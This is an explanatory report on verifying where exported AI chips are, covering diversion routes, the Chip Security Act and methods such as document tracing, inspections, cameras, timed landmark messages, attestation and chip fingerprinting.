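# Verifying where AI chips are, and combining evidence that conflicts

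## What it means to verify where a chip is

Location verification for AI chips means checking whether an advanced chip is where its seller or owner has declared it to be. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and large data centres run thousands of them. The United States controls their export. To export to many destinations, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, and the export terms limit where the chips may go afterwards. Checking whether the chips stayed within those limits is a separate task, for which BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

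The verifier is whoever gathers evidence on the question and reaches a conclusion. That could be BIS, the exporting company or an independent auditor. No scheme for accrediting such auditors exists yet, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a survey of checks that could start within about a year.

### Diversion, and what verification is for

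Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. It is hard to detect because of the way chips reach the market. Designers such as Nvidia sell some chips directly, but many pass through server builders, a few big distributors and then a scattered network of small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a reseller's diversion only if they knew it was intended, though they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

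*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article by Erich Grunewald in Transformer, describes how chips usually reach China. A shell company or distributor in a third country, often Malaysia, imports them legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and a fraud case against three men in Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

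That position is hard to hold now. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and in December the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed further smuggling indictments (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Indictments are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators noticed. Still, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats diversion as "indisputable" and its exact volume as unknown. Both judgements seem right. Nobody can give a defensible figure for the share of exported chips that have been diverted, which is the number a verifier would most like to start from.

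The first purpose of verification is to catch diversion, or at least to show investigators where to look. CSET expects it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to stop smuggling outright. Avellar and Grunewald similarly consider a method worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible. On their account, verification only detects violations, and someone still has to investigate and then act.

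Verifying where chips are could also support a future agreement between governments to limit large-scale AI development. Each government would want to know what computing power the others had and where it was. Diverted chips would be missing from every government's count, and they are difficult to trace or recover. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a place to try out the methods that such an agreement would need.

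A chip's location is one of several things a regulator may want to know. Avellar and Grunewald separate it from who is using the chip and what they are using it for. A chip that never leaves its data centre in Malaysia will pass every location check, even if it is doing work over the internet for a customer in China.

### The location claim

A verifier can test a location claim, which states that a particular chip was in a particular region during a particular period. An example is "The chip with this serial number was in Malaysia from 1 to 31 March." The statement "Our chips are in Malaysia" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which chips or what period.

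Each part can be false while the other two are true. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment in the Super Micro case, the defendants staged non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. An inspector who counted the machines would have been right about the building and the day but wrong about the chips, because counting machines does not establish which chips are in them.

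The region can be a single data centre, a country, or everywhere outside a list of forbidden countries. The same evidence may bear differently on claims about each. If a chip moves from one Malaysian data centre to another, a claim that it is in the first building becomes false, but a claim that it is in Malaysia stays true. Whether the move matters depends on the export terms, and US rules cover some transfers within a foreign country.

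People most easily forget the period. A check, whether an inspector's visit or an exchange of messages with the chip, shows where the chip was only at the time of the check. If two good checks are three months apart, the verifier has to infer where the chip was in between. Chips also spend time in transit and in warehouses, and a check that needs a working network connection gives little information about a chip in a crate.

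### An easier question than "where is it?"

Much of the policy debate is about one way of gathering evidence, which is to time messages exchanged between a chip and a landmark, a server at a known location. The round-trip time is the time between sending a message and receiving the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a short round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Attestation is a cryptographic statement that proves the chip's identity and, in some systems, the state of its software. It shows that the reply came from this chip and not another machine.

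Evidence of this kind is usually coarse, but it is still precise enough to check many location claims. Suppose a verifier can establish only that a chip is within 600 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur. That circle includes all of peninsular Malaysia, but also Singapore, much of Sumatra and the far south of Thailand, so the evidence does not even show that the chip is in Malaysia. But if the concern is that the chip has gone to mainland China, the evidence rules that out, because mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur.

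Finding a chip means narrowing its possible location to a city or a building. To check whether it has left a permitted region, the verifier only has to show that all of its possible locations are on one side of a border. The precision needed depends on how far the declared site is from the nearest forbidden territory. Locating a chip to within 600 kilometres is easily precise enough in Kuala Lumpur, but in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, it would not show which side of the border the chip is on.

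### Three possible answers

*R* is the region named in the claim. *F*, the feasible region, is all the places that the accepted evidence leaves possible for this chip in this period. If *F* is not empty, there are three cases.

- If *F* lies wholly inside *R*, the evidence is consistent with the claim.
- If *F* and *R* do not overlap at all, the evidence is inconsistent with the claim.
- If *F* lies partly inside *R* and partly outside it, the claim is undecided.

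"Consistent" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech, where evidence is consistent with a claim if it merely fails to contradict it. The Kuala Lumpur circle is consistent with "this chip is outside mainland China", inconsistent with "this chip is in Japan", and leaves "this chip is in Malaysia" undecided. An empty *F* means that the pieces of evidence contradict one another, so at least one of them is wrong. The claim is then also undecided until the verifier finds the fault. Shipping records and inspection reports do not define a precise area on a map, so the boundaries between the three answers depend on how much confidence the verifier demands.

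Verification needs an "undecided" answer, even though officials must either act or not act. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated the controls, but evidence often falls short of that for ordinary reasons. The chip may be switched off, in a warehouse, behind a network fault, or near a border. A verifier allowed only two answers would have to choose one in each of these cases without enough evidence for either.

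When a chip fails to reply to a location check, the result should be "undecided", which leads to a repeated measurement, a request for records, or a visit. If every such chip counted as missing, a fleet of 100,000 chips with one in a hundred off on the day of the check would produce 1,000 false alarms about chips that are where they should be. If failing to reply counted as compliance, a diverted chip could pass simply by not replying, and the check would have no value against the people it was meant for. Avellar and Grunewald's layered scheme follows this approach, with cheap timing checks running continuously and video or on-site inspections following when something looks wrong.

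### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write location verification into US law is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a looser version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

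The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then offered a full text for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that the Secretary names. The central duty therefore involves the easier of the two questions, since it requires showing only that a chip has not gone to one of those countries, rather than where it is.

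The text covers chips designed or marketed for data centres and leaves out ordinary central processors and network switches. It lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary considers reliable;
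- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted landmark server exchanges messages with the chip through secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that the Secretary finds can demonstrate "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion to such a destination has occurred.

"Attestation" in this list means a company's formal assurance about its stock, not cryptographic attestation. The text doesn't define "reliable verification" or "significant confidence", so Commerce would have to decide how much evidence is enough. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

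One clause comes close to recognising the undecided answer. It allows the final rule to require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The clause does not treat this failure as proof of diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version at length. That version required the rule to include this duty, but by June the wording had changed from "includes" to "may include".

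Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, also objects that it requires only one mechanism, which makes inspections optional. This matters for combining evidence because a company could comply with one kind of evidence and leave the verifier nothing to compare it with. Rehman also complains that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, and that the stronger mechanisms Commerce may require after a later assessment could take about four years to arrive. The Secretary may, but need not, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would in effect be a chip registry. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because a future treaty could draw on it.

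The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that stops a chip working outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware, and its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. It would also have to advise Congress on whether chips with the required mechanisms could go to more countries under more flexible rules, which gives exporters some reason to want the system to work. The expected cost to the government is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts it at ten extra staff and $12 million up to 2031 for the version that left committee. Industry groups dispute that the tracking is feasible.

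Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Five days later a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. The licence requirement would address part of what location checks miss. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, names the Chip Security Act as one of the three measures in the text. Negotiators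 softened at least one of the other two before the release, so the June wording is a guide to the tracking provisions but may differ from them in detail.

On 9 December the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers still had to vote on it. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this one takes effect before the new year with the June timetable unchanged, Commerce will have until the end of 2027 to put the first requirements in place.

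## Choosing the sources of location evidence

The Chip Security Act would let companies comply through audits, company assurances, timed messages or some other mechanism, which provide different kinds of evidence. An auditor in a data centre sees machines and labels. A bill of lading, the document that travels with a cargo, shows what the shipper declared. A timed reply shows that a chip was close enough to a landmark to answer when it did. The verifier always has to infer the chip's location from this evidence, and the inference can fail at different points depending on the method.

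The choice of sources also depends on the stage of the chip's life, because some methods work only while the chip is running and others work only while people are still documenting it.

### Export documents

Avellar and Grunewald propose taking a random sample of exported chips and tracing each one through its documents, from the manufacturer to the final data centre. A reviewer first checks whether the parties, quantities and destination in the licence, invoice and purchase order match those in the electronic filing that exporters must make before shipment. The reviewer then compares all of these documents with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts to see whether the goods moved as declared. Language models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the legal authority to do this, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

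Document checks need no access to a data centre, and they cover transit and storage, where most other methods provide no evidence. But people can forge receipts, and a shell company can produce genuine paperwork for a sale meant only to move the chips on. The trail also tends to stop at the first foreign resale, because following it further requires the reseller's own records, and getting those may take another government's help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit document checks to confirming that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

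Documents become more useful when a verifier compares them with a physical count. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power smugglers have taken to China, cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Neither number would look odd on its own. The gap between them doesn't show where the other chips are, and some could be in storage, but it gives an investigator a specific question to ask the company.

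### Inspectors on site

In an on-site inspection, an inspector visits the building, reads the serial numbers on a sample of chips and compares them with the numbers reported to BIS. An inspection works on chips that have no power or network connection, so it can cover warehouses as well as data centres. It also needs more access than any other method, because the owner has to let an outsider get close to the machines.

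An inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a building, and the existing lists are poor. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many should be in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but one group of approved foreign data centres, which BIS calls Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. Without a list, an inspector can still notice that a building is too small for the number of chips its owner claims to keep there.

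The Super Micro case shows how a visit can produce false evidence. According to Epoch AI's summary, prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China. The replica servers described earlier were meant to satisfy inspectors. The indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection, so the deception extended to the people vouching for the equipment.

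No court has tested these allegations yet, but the weakness they describe is real whatever the verdict. An inspector who only reads labels cannot detect a convincing replica.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking each representative's credentials against a list submitted in advance, testing that the equipment works, and examining labels for tampering. The strongest check is to power up a chip and verify its identity by attestation, but this takes longer. Rehman's objection to predictable inspections also applies here, because owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Two inspection reports with the same conclusion can therefore deserve very different weight. A count of labels on an agreed date is weak evidence because a determined smuggler could defeat it, while a surprise visit in which a sample of chips passed attestation is about as strong as location evidence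 can be.

### Fixed cameras and guided video

Permanently installed cameras can cover the time between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, already watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. In Iraq, a UN commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that carry a cryptographic identity certificate, so that an auditor can tell which device recorded the footage. Each camera would be in view of at least one other, which would record any attempt to tamper with it. Laser scanners could monitor the same space, so anyone faking the scene would have to deceive two kinds of sensor.

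A camera trained on a rack gives good evidence that nobody has removed the rack, but much weaker evidence about what is inside. If the servers were already replicas when the camera was installed, even months of flawless footage would not reveal it. Someone could also replace the feed with fake video, which software can now generate convincingly in real time. Avellar and Grunewald treat this as a significant threat, and propose that the auditor control an encrypted stream and ask staff to do unscripted things in front of the camera.

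The auditor-directed walkthrough relies entirely on that interaction. An employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, which may be to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold up a code issued moments before. This suits sites where fixed cameras are impractical, and the owner does not have to admit anyone. However, it does not provide a continuous record, and it depends on the auditor asking for things that the other side could not have prepared. The video could also be live but show the wrong building. Signed time and location data in the video make this harder to fake, and the auditor can compare the rooms with a floor plan supplied beforehand.

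Cameras and visits at a declared data centre can reveal that chips are missing from it, but not that they are running in an undeclared building. Nuclear inspectors met the same limit in Iraq. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency then moved towards assessing everything it knew about a country.

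### Short-notice return of chosen chips

BIS could have owners send chips in for inspection instead of sending inspectors to the chips. It would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. The method works for chips in storage as well as those in use, and it is the only one that puts the chip itself in the verifier's hands.

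Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small, because data centres replace faulty processors anyway. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock while the chosen chip was away. The argument is weaker for some newer systems, because they mount several processors on one board and an owner may have to send back much more than a single GPU.

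How much a prompt return proves about a chip's location depends on the deadline. A chip that arrives within 48 hours could have come from anywhere within 48 hours' journey, which by air can include several countries. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which reduces the risk that a chip is sent from an unauthorised place. The receiving staff would need training to recognise a replica or a chip carrying another chip's serial number. They would also need secure storage, which most diplomatic posts lack. To limit the expense, the programme could start in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

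### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends locating chips by timing messages and advises against relying on satellite positioning alone. It makes this recommendation although it gives satellite positioning a typical accuracy of about 3 to 100 metres and puts the accuracy of timed messages at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

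Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and as Transformer notes, they do not get through the walls of a data centre. The more serious problem is that a satellite receiver works out its own position and then reports it, so the verifier has to rely on a device in the owner's possession and on radio signals that anyone can imitate with cheap equipment. A tracker attached to a crate has a better view of the sky during shipping, but it only shows where the crate is, not where the chips are.

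Internet address records have a similar weakness. Machines communicate over the internet through numerical addresses, and databases link blocks of these addresses to places. Looking up an address costs almost nothing and doesn't need the owner's cooperation. But the address shows where traffic joins the public internet, which can be far from the machine that sent it, and companies often route traffic through another country for ordinary business reasons. IAPS groups these records with methods that locate a device from nearby Wi-Fi routers or mobile-phone masts. Those methods can be accurate to 50 to 500 metres in cities, but they would usually require adding an antenna to the chip, and they too rely on infrastructure that was not built to resist deception.

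IAPS considers both kinds of evidence probably good enough for a company that fears being caught, for example because it depends on a regulator's goodwill. They are not good enough when the owner has a strong incentive to cheat. An address in the right country is then very weak evidence that the chip is there, but one in the wrong country is still worth asking about, since a careless smuggler may not have disguised it.

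### Timed messages to landmarks

With timing, the verifier does not have to trust the position a device reports, because no owner can make a reply arrive faster than the speed of light allows. The verifier needs no access to the building, and the method does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. The method does require the owner's cooperation, because the chip must have a working connection to the landmarks. IAPS describes the mechanism as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, rather than a way to monitor owners without their consent.

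A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because congestion or an indirect route makes the chip look farther away than it is, and an owner could add delay on purpose. If the verifier converts time into distance using ordinary internet speeds, a faster private line can make the chip look closer than it is. Anyone who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements. IAPS warned in 2024 that moderately and highly capable adversaries could manipulate timing. It also suggested watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual round-trip time. A jump may mean that the chip has moved or that the data centre has changed its network provider.

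A chip must be installed, powered and connected before it can reply to a landmark, so even a nearby landmark cannot detect chips in transit or storage. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China.

The gap also covers the period when chips are commonly diverted. On the usual smuggling route, the chips need never run in the country to which the exporter sent them. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that timing could not detect diversion during transit. It might detect it later, if the chip came online at its new location and exchanged messages with the landmarks. If the new owner kept the chip off the outside network, the verifier would know only that a chip expected in Malaysia had never replied, which would also happen if a new data centre opened late. Shipping records,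 a visit to the warehouse or a return request could help distinguish the two cases.

### Timing systems that already exist

Timing-based location checks have quickly gone from proposal to product. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes an early demonstration in which a start-up programmed an Nvidia H100 to exchange messages with Google data centres around the world. The response times located the chip to within about 500 kilometres, slightly more precisely than in the Kuala Lumpur example. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, and one successful trial is little evidence of how the method would perform against an owner trying to defeat it.

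Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Installation was optional, and the tool was mainly meant to let customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. It estimates chips' locations from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines these delays with telemetry, which is operating data sent back by the customers' servers. At the time, Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

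The company's position changed within a year. On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would expand its compliance programmes to strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence will become compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. BIS audits use the tool's records of chip identity and location, and Nvidia will go on checking customers' sites after delivery. The software is free. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as aiming to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion".

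These developments make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but the product itself is better evidence than either side's account.

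Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The early coverage is also unlikely to be representative, because customers who volunteer to have their chips located are probably not diverting them. The new requirement reaches cloud companies that would not have volunteered. It is less effective against a shell company that buys servers from a reseller, sends them abroad and closes down.

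Another concern is that Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that measure where they are. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks and the servers that collect their reports. A single body would also keep track of each chip's intended location even when the chip changes hands, which would help with the resales that make export documents unreliable evidence of location.

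Extending such a system to every controlled chip would take more work. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who expects Nvidia to need only a modest update to its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware. The article adds that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from a US think tank, cites a range of 39 to 500 landmarks from CSET's analysis. It also notes that some controlled chips lack the protected processing area that the preferred design needs.

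R Street's larger objection is that opening a network path to that protected area would create a security weakness in every tracked chip and "invalidate the purpose" of having the area. The second claim is overstated, since proving a chip's identity to a distant party is already one of the area's functions. But any new code there needs careful review, and attackers would have reason to try to disable a worldwide set of landmarks, so a verifier would have to expect part of the network to be down at times.

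### How two assessments rate the methods

Avellar and Grunewald rate their methods for maturity, effectiveness and the access they require. They judge effectiveness against three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, businesses buying through shell companies, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means a method is difficult for any of these to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor has a way round it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

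CSET asks whether a method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that a verifier can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to use, the method withstands attempts to cheat, and the verifier can repeat it. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing currently meet all four criteria. The other methods in CSET's review fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

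| Method | Stage at which it works | Maturity (Avellar and Grunewald) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Transit, storage, delivery | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Not in its review |
| On-site inspection | Storage and use | Established | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Mainly use | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
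| Auditor-directed video | Storage and use | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Short-notice return | Storage and use | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Satellite positioning | Mainly transit | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Internet address records | Use, when online | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Timed messages | Use, when online | Novel | High | Not invasive | Yes |

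The two assessments agree on inspection and timing but disagree about returning chips, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective and CSET finds insufficiently secure. CSET's caution seems justified for now. The method depends on embassy staff recognising a substituted chip and on a deadline short enough to exclude neighbouring countries. Nobody has yet shown that either works in practice.

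Some of the "high" ratings also look generous. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that people can evade timing checks, and IAPS's warning about capable adversaries applies to the state-linked organisations that a "high" rating is meant to cover. Inspections are also rated "high" despite the Super Micro allegations, which is reasonable only if inspectors do the additional checks that the paper recommends. A single rating also hides differences between stages of a chip's life, since timing may work well on a running chip but cannot work on one in a warehouse. The label "novel" described timing fairly in September 2026 but is already out of date, because Nvidia is making its tool compulsory for a class of customers.

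CSET prefers a centralised timing system, with physical inspections to investigate the leads it produces. Under its proposal, companies could at first use any method that met the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could either require the best method or leave the choice open.

### What the methods cost

IAPS suggested in 2024 that a software-only timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald attribute higher figures to the same report: under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. The higher figures are safer for planning because a worldwide network could need hundreds of secure servers. Even so, $12.5 million a year across 100,000 chips is $125 per chip each year, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

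CSET's 2026 assessment is more guarded, calling the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timing with inspections, and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. CSET expects timing's advantage to grow as more chips go into use, because a landmark can check many chips but an inspector has to travel to every site.

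A result this consistent is good evidence that timing is the cheaper way to check large numbers of running chips. But it depends on the researchers' assumptions about how often each method would miss a diverted chip, and neither method has much of a track record. Timing's low average cost per detection also wouldn't help a verifier worried mainly about chips in warehouses, who would still have to pay for inspections or return requests however many landmarks were running.

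## Confirming that the right chip answered

Timing is the cheapest way to check large numbers of running chips, but a quick reply shows only that some machine is nearby, not which one. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to the network address that a data centre has given for one of its chips, and a reply arrives four milliseconds later. If the message travelled by optical fibre, the machine that replied is within about 400 kilometres of the landmark. It may be the chip the data centre registered at that address, but it may also be another chip of the same model or an ordinary server. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes the danger that a decoy stays behind to answer after the real chip has gone.

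IAPS therefore divides a timing scheme into measuring how far away the responding device is and proving which device it is. The 2024 report concentrated on distance and left many questions about identity open.

The chip has to prove that it holds something another machine cannot copy. Its serial number isn't enough, because anyone who has read it can repeat it.

### Challenge and response

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses in the silicon of its recent data-centre GPUs. The key is a long, secret number with which the chip can sign messages. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one. A verifier can use these keys to test a chip's identity in five steps.

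1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts the number into a report on its own state, signs the report and sends it back.
3. The verifier checks the signature, and checks that the number in the report is the one it sent.
4. The verifier checks the chip's certificate, a statement signed by the manufacturer that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.
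5. The verifier looks the chip up in the chip registry to see who should have it and where.

The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that Nvidia's verification software returns, has an entry for whether the two numbers match.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how the certificate check works from patents, open-source code and experiments, because Nvidia publishes few specifications. When the chip starts, it measures its security settings and derives a second key from the measurements. It uses the permanent key in its fuses to certify this second key, which signs the reports. The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the reporting key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered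 with the software that supplies the others, and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

The report also contains 64 records of the chip's firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. This matters for location because the verifier relies on the firmware to sign only what it should, so a signature from a genuine chip running altered firmware would be less reliable evidence.

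An outside body can run all these checks, but not independently of Nvidia. Intel runs a service on its own machines that verifies Nvidia GPUs, but the service still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. BIS can probably accept this. A foreign government relying on the same checks under an international agreement might not want to depend on certificates from one American company.

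Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The tool's location estimate for an H200 therefore currently comes without this attestation to prove which chip it concerns. Hopper hardware is capable of attestation, since Transformer reports that a demonstration of timed location checks used it on H100s.

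### What the registry adds

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip with a particular key answered. The verifier still needs to know who owns the chip and where it should be. IAPS suggests that a chip registry might record each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it is meant to run. Mobile networks do something similar when they check a phone's identification number against a list of stolen handsets.

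The look-up can produce several kinds of mismatch. The key may belong to a chip that the registry assigns to another company, which suggests an unreported sale. It may belong to a different chip at the same site, perhaps because a technician swapped two boards. Or the registry may have no entry for the key.

Many mismatches will be innocent if owners do not keep the registry up to date. At the replacement rate of the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a fleet of 100,000 chips would get about 450 new ones a year, and each would appear to be the wrong chip until someone updated the registry. In a later paper on implementation, IAPS proposes that owners report events such as resale and decommissioning. The June text of the Chip Security Act leaves the registry optional, so verifiers could have good signatures before they have a good list to compare them with.

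### The host processor in between

GPUs are specialised for calculation, and most cannot run the verification exchange themselves. The host, which is the central processor (CPU) of the GPU's server, runs the exchange for them. In Fleet Intelligence, a small program on the host collects evidence signed by the GPU and sends it to Nvidia's attestation service, once a day or on demand.

The owner controls the host, so the verifier has to know what the host could do on its own. IAPS proposes that the host should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. The host must not be able to create such messages, copy the accelerator's credentials or use them remotely.

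Confirming that the right chip answered matters most for the timed messages. In the IAPS design, the chip and the landmark first identify each other with certificates and set up an encrypted connection, and the landmark then sends repeated timed messages over it. That order keeps the slow cryptography out of the measurement. But if the host holds the keys to the connection, it can answer the timed messages without involving the GPU, and the round-trip time locates only the host. If the GPU has to contribute something fresh to each timed reply, the measurement includes the trip from host to GPU and back, so the distance limit applies to the GPU as well.

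Attesting only when the server starts would not be enough. Nvidia says that attestation in its confidential-computing products, which protect customers' data on rented machines, typically happens once, at start-up. That suits a customer who is about to load a secret model, but a verifier timing messages three weeks later would still need to know that the same GPU was behind the host.

Those products provide part of the link. Some Intel and AMD processors have a protected area that the server's operator cannot normally read or alter. Software in this area checks the GPU and opens an encrypted channel to it, and Nvidia's service can verify evidence from both processors together. The design already allows for a dishonest operator, so it suits location checks better than one that trusts the operator. An encrypted channel does not show how far apart its two ends are, but some newer products limit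 that distance by mounting the CPU and GPU together.

For the switches in its GB200 systems, Nvidia keeps some identity keys in the device itself and others in a separate security component. A signature from the separate component proves that the component is present, but the verifier needs other evidence that it is still attached to the device it represents.

Even with all these links in place, the keys may not be secure against an owner who has physical access to the chip and the means to attack it.

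### Fingerprints as a second form of identity

No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Tiny differences in the silicon make some parts of one chip slightly faster than the same parts of another. Software can measure this pattern, called a hardware fingerprint, which could identify a chip even if someone had copied its key.

*CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising central processors, gives two requirements for a fingerprint: uniqueness and stability. Two devices should be unlikely to share a fingerprint, because otherwise the wrong chip could pass the check. The fingerprint should also survive natural change and deliberate interference, or the right chip could fail.

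Tee and Happel get theirs from a race between parts of the GPU. A GPU does its calculations in many separate units called streaming multiprocessors, and an H200 has 132 of them. The program selects one thread, or sequence of instructions, on each unit, and these threads all try to add one to the same counter. Each thread records the number it found there, which gives its place in the order. Over many rounds, the order reflects the physical differences between the units.

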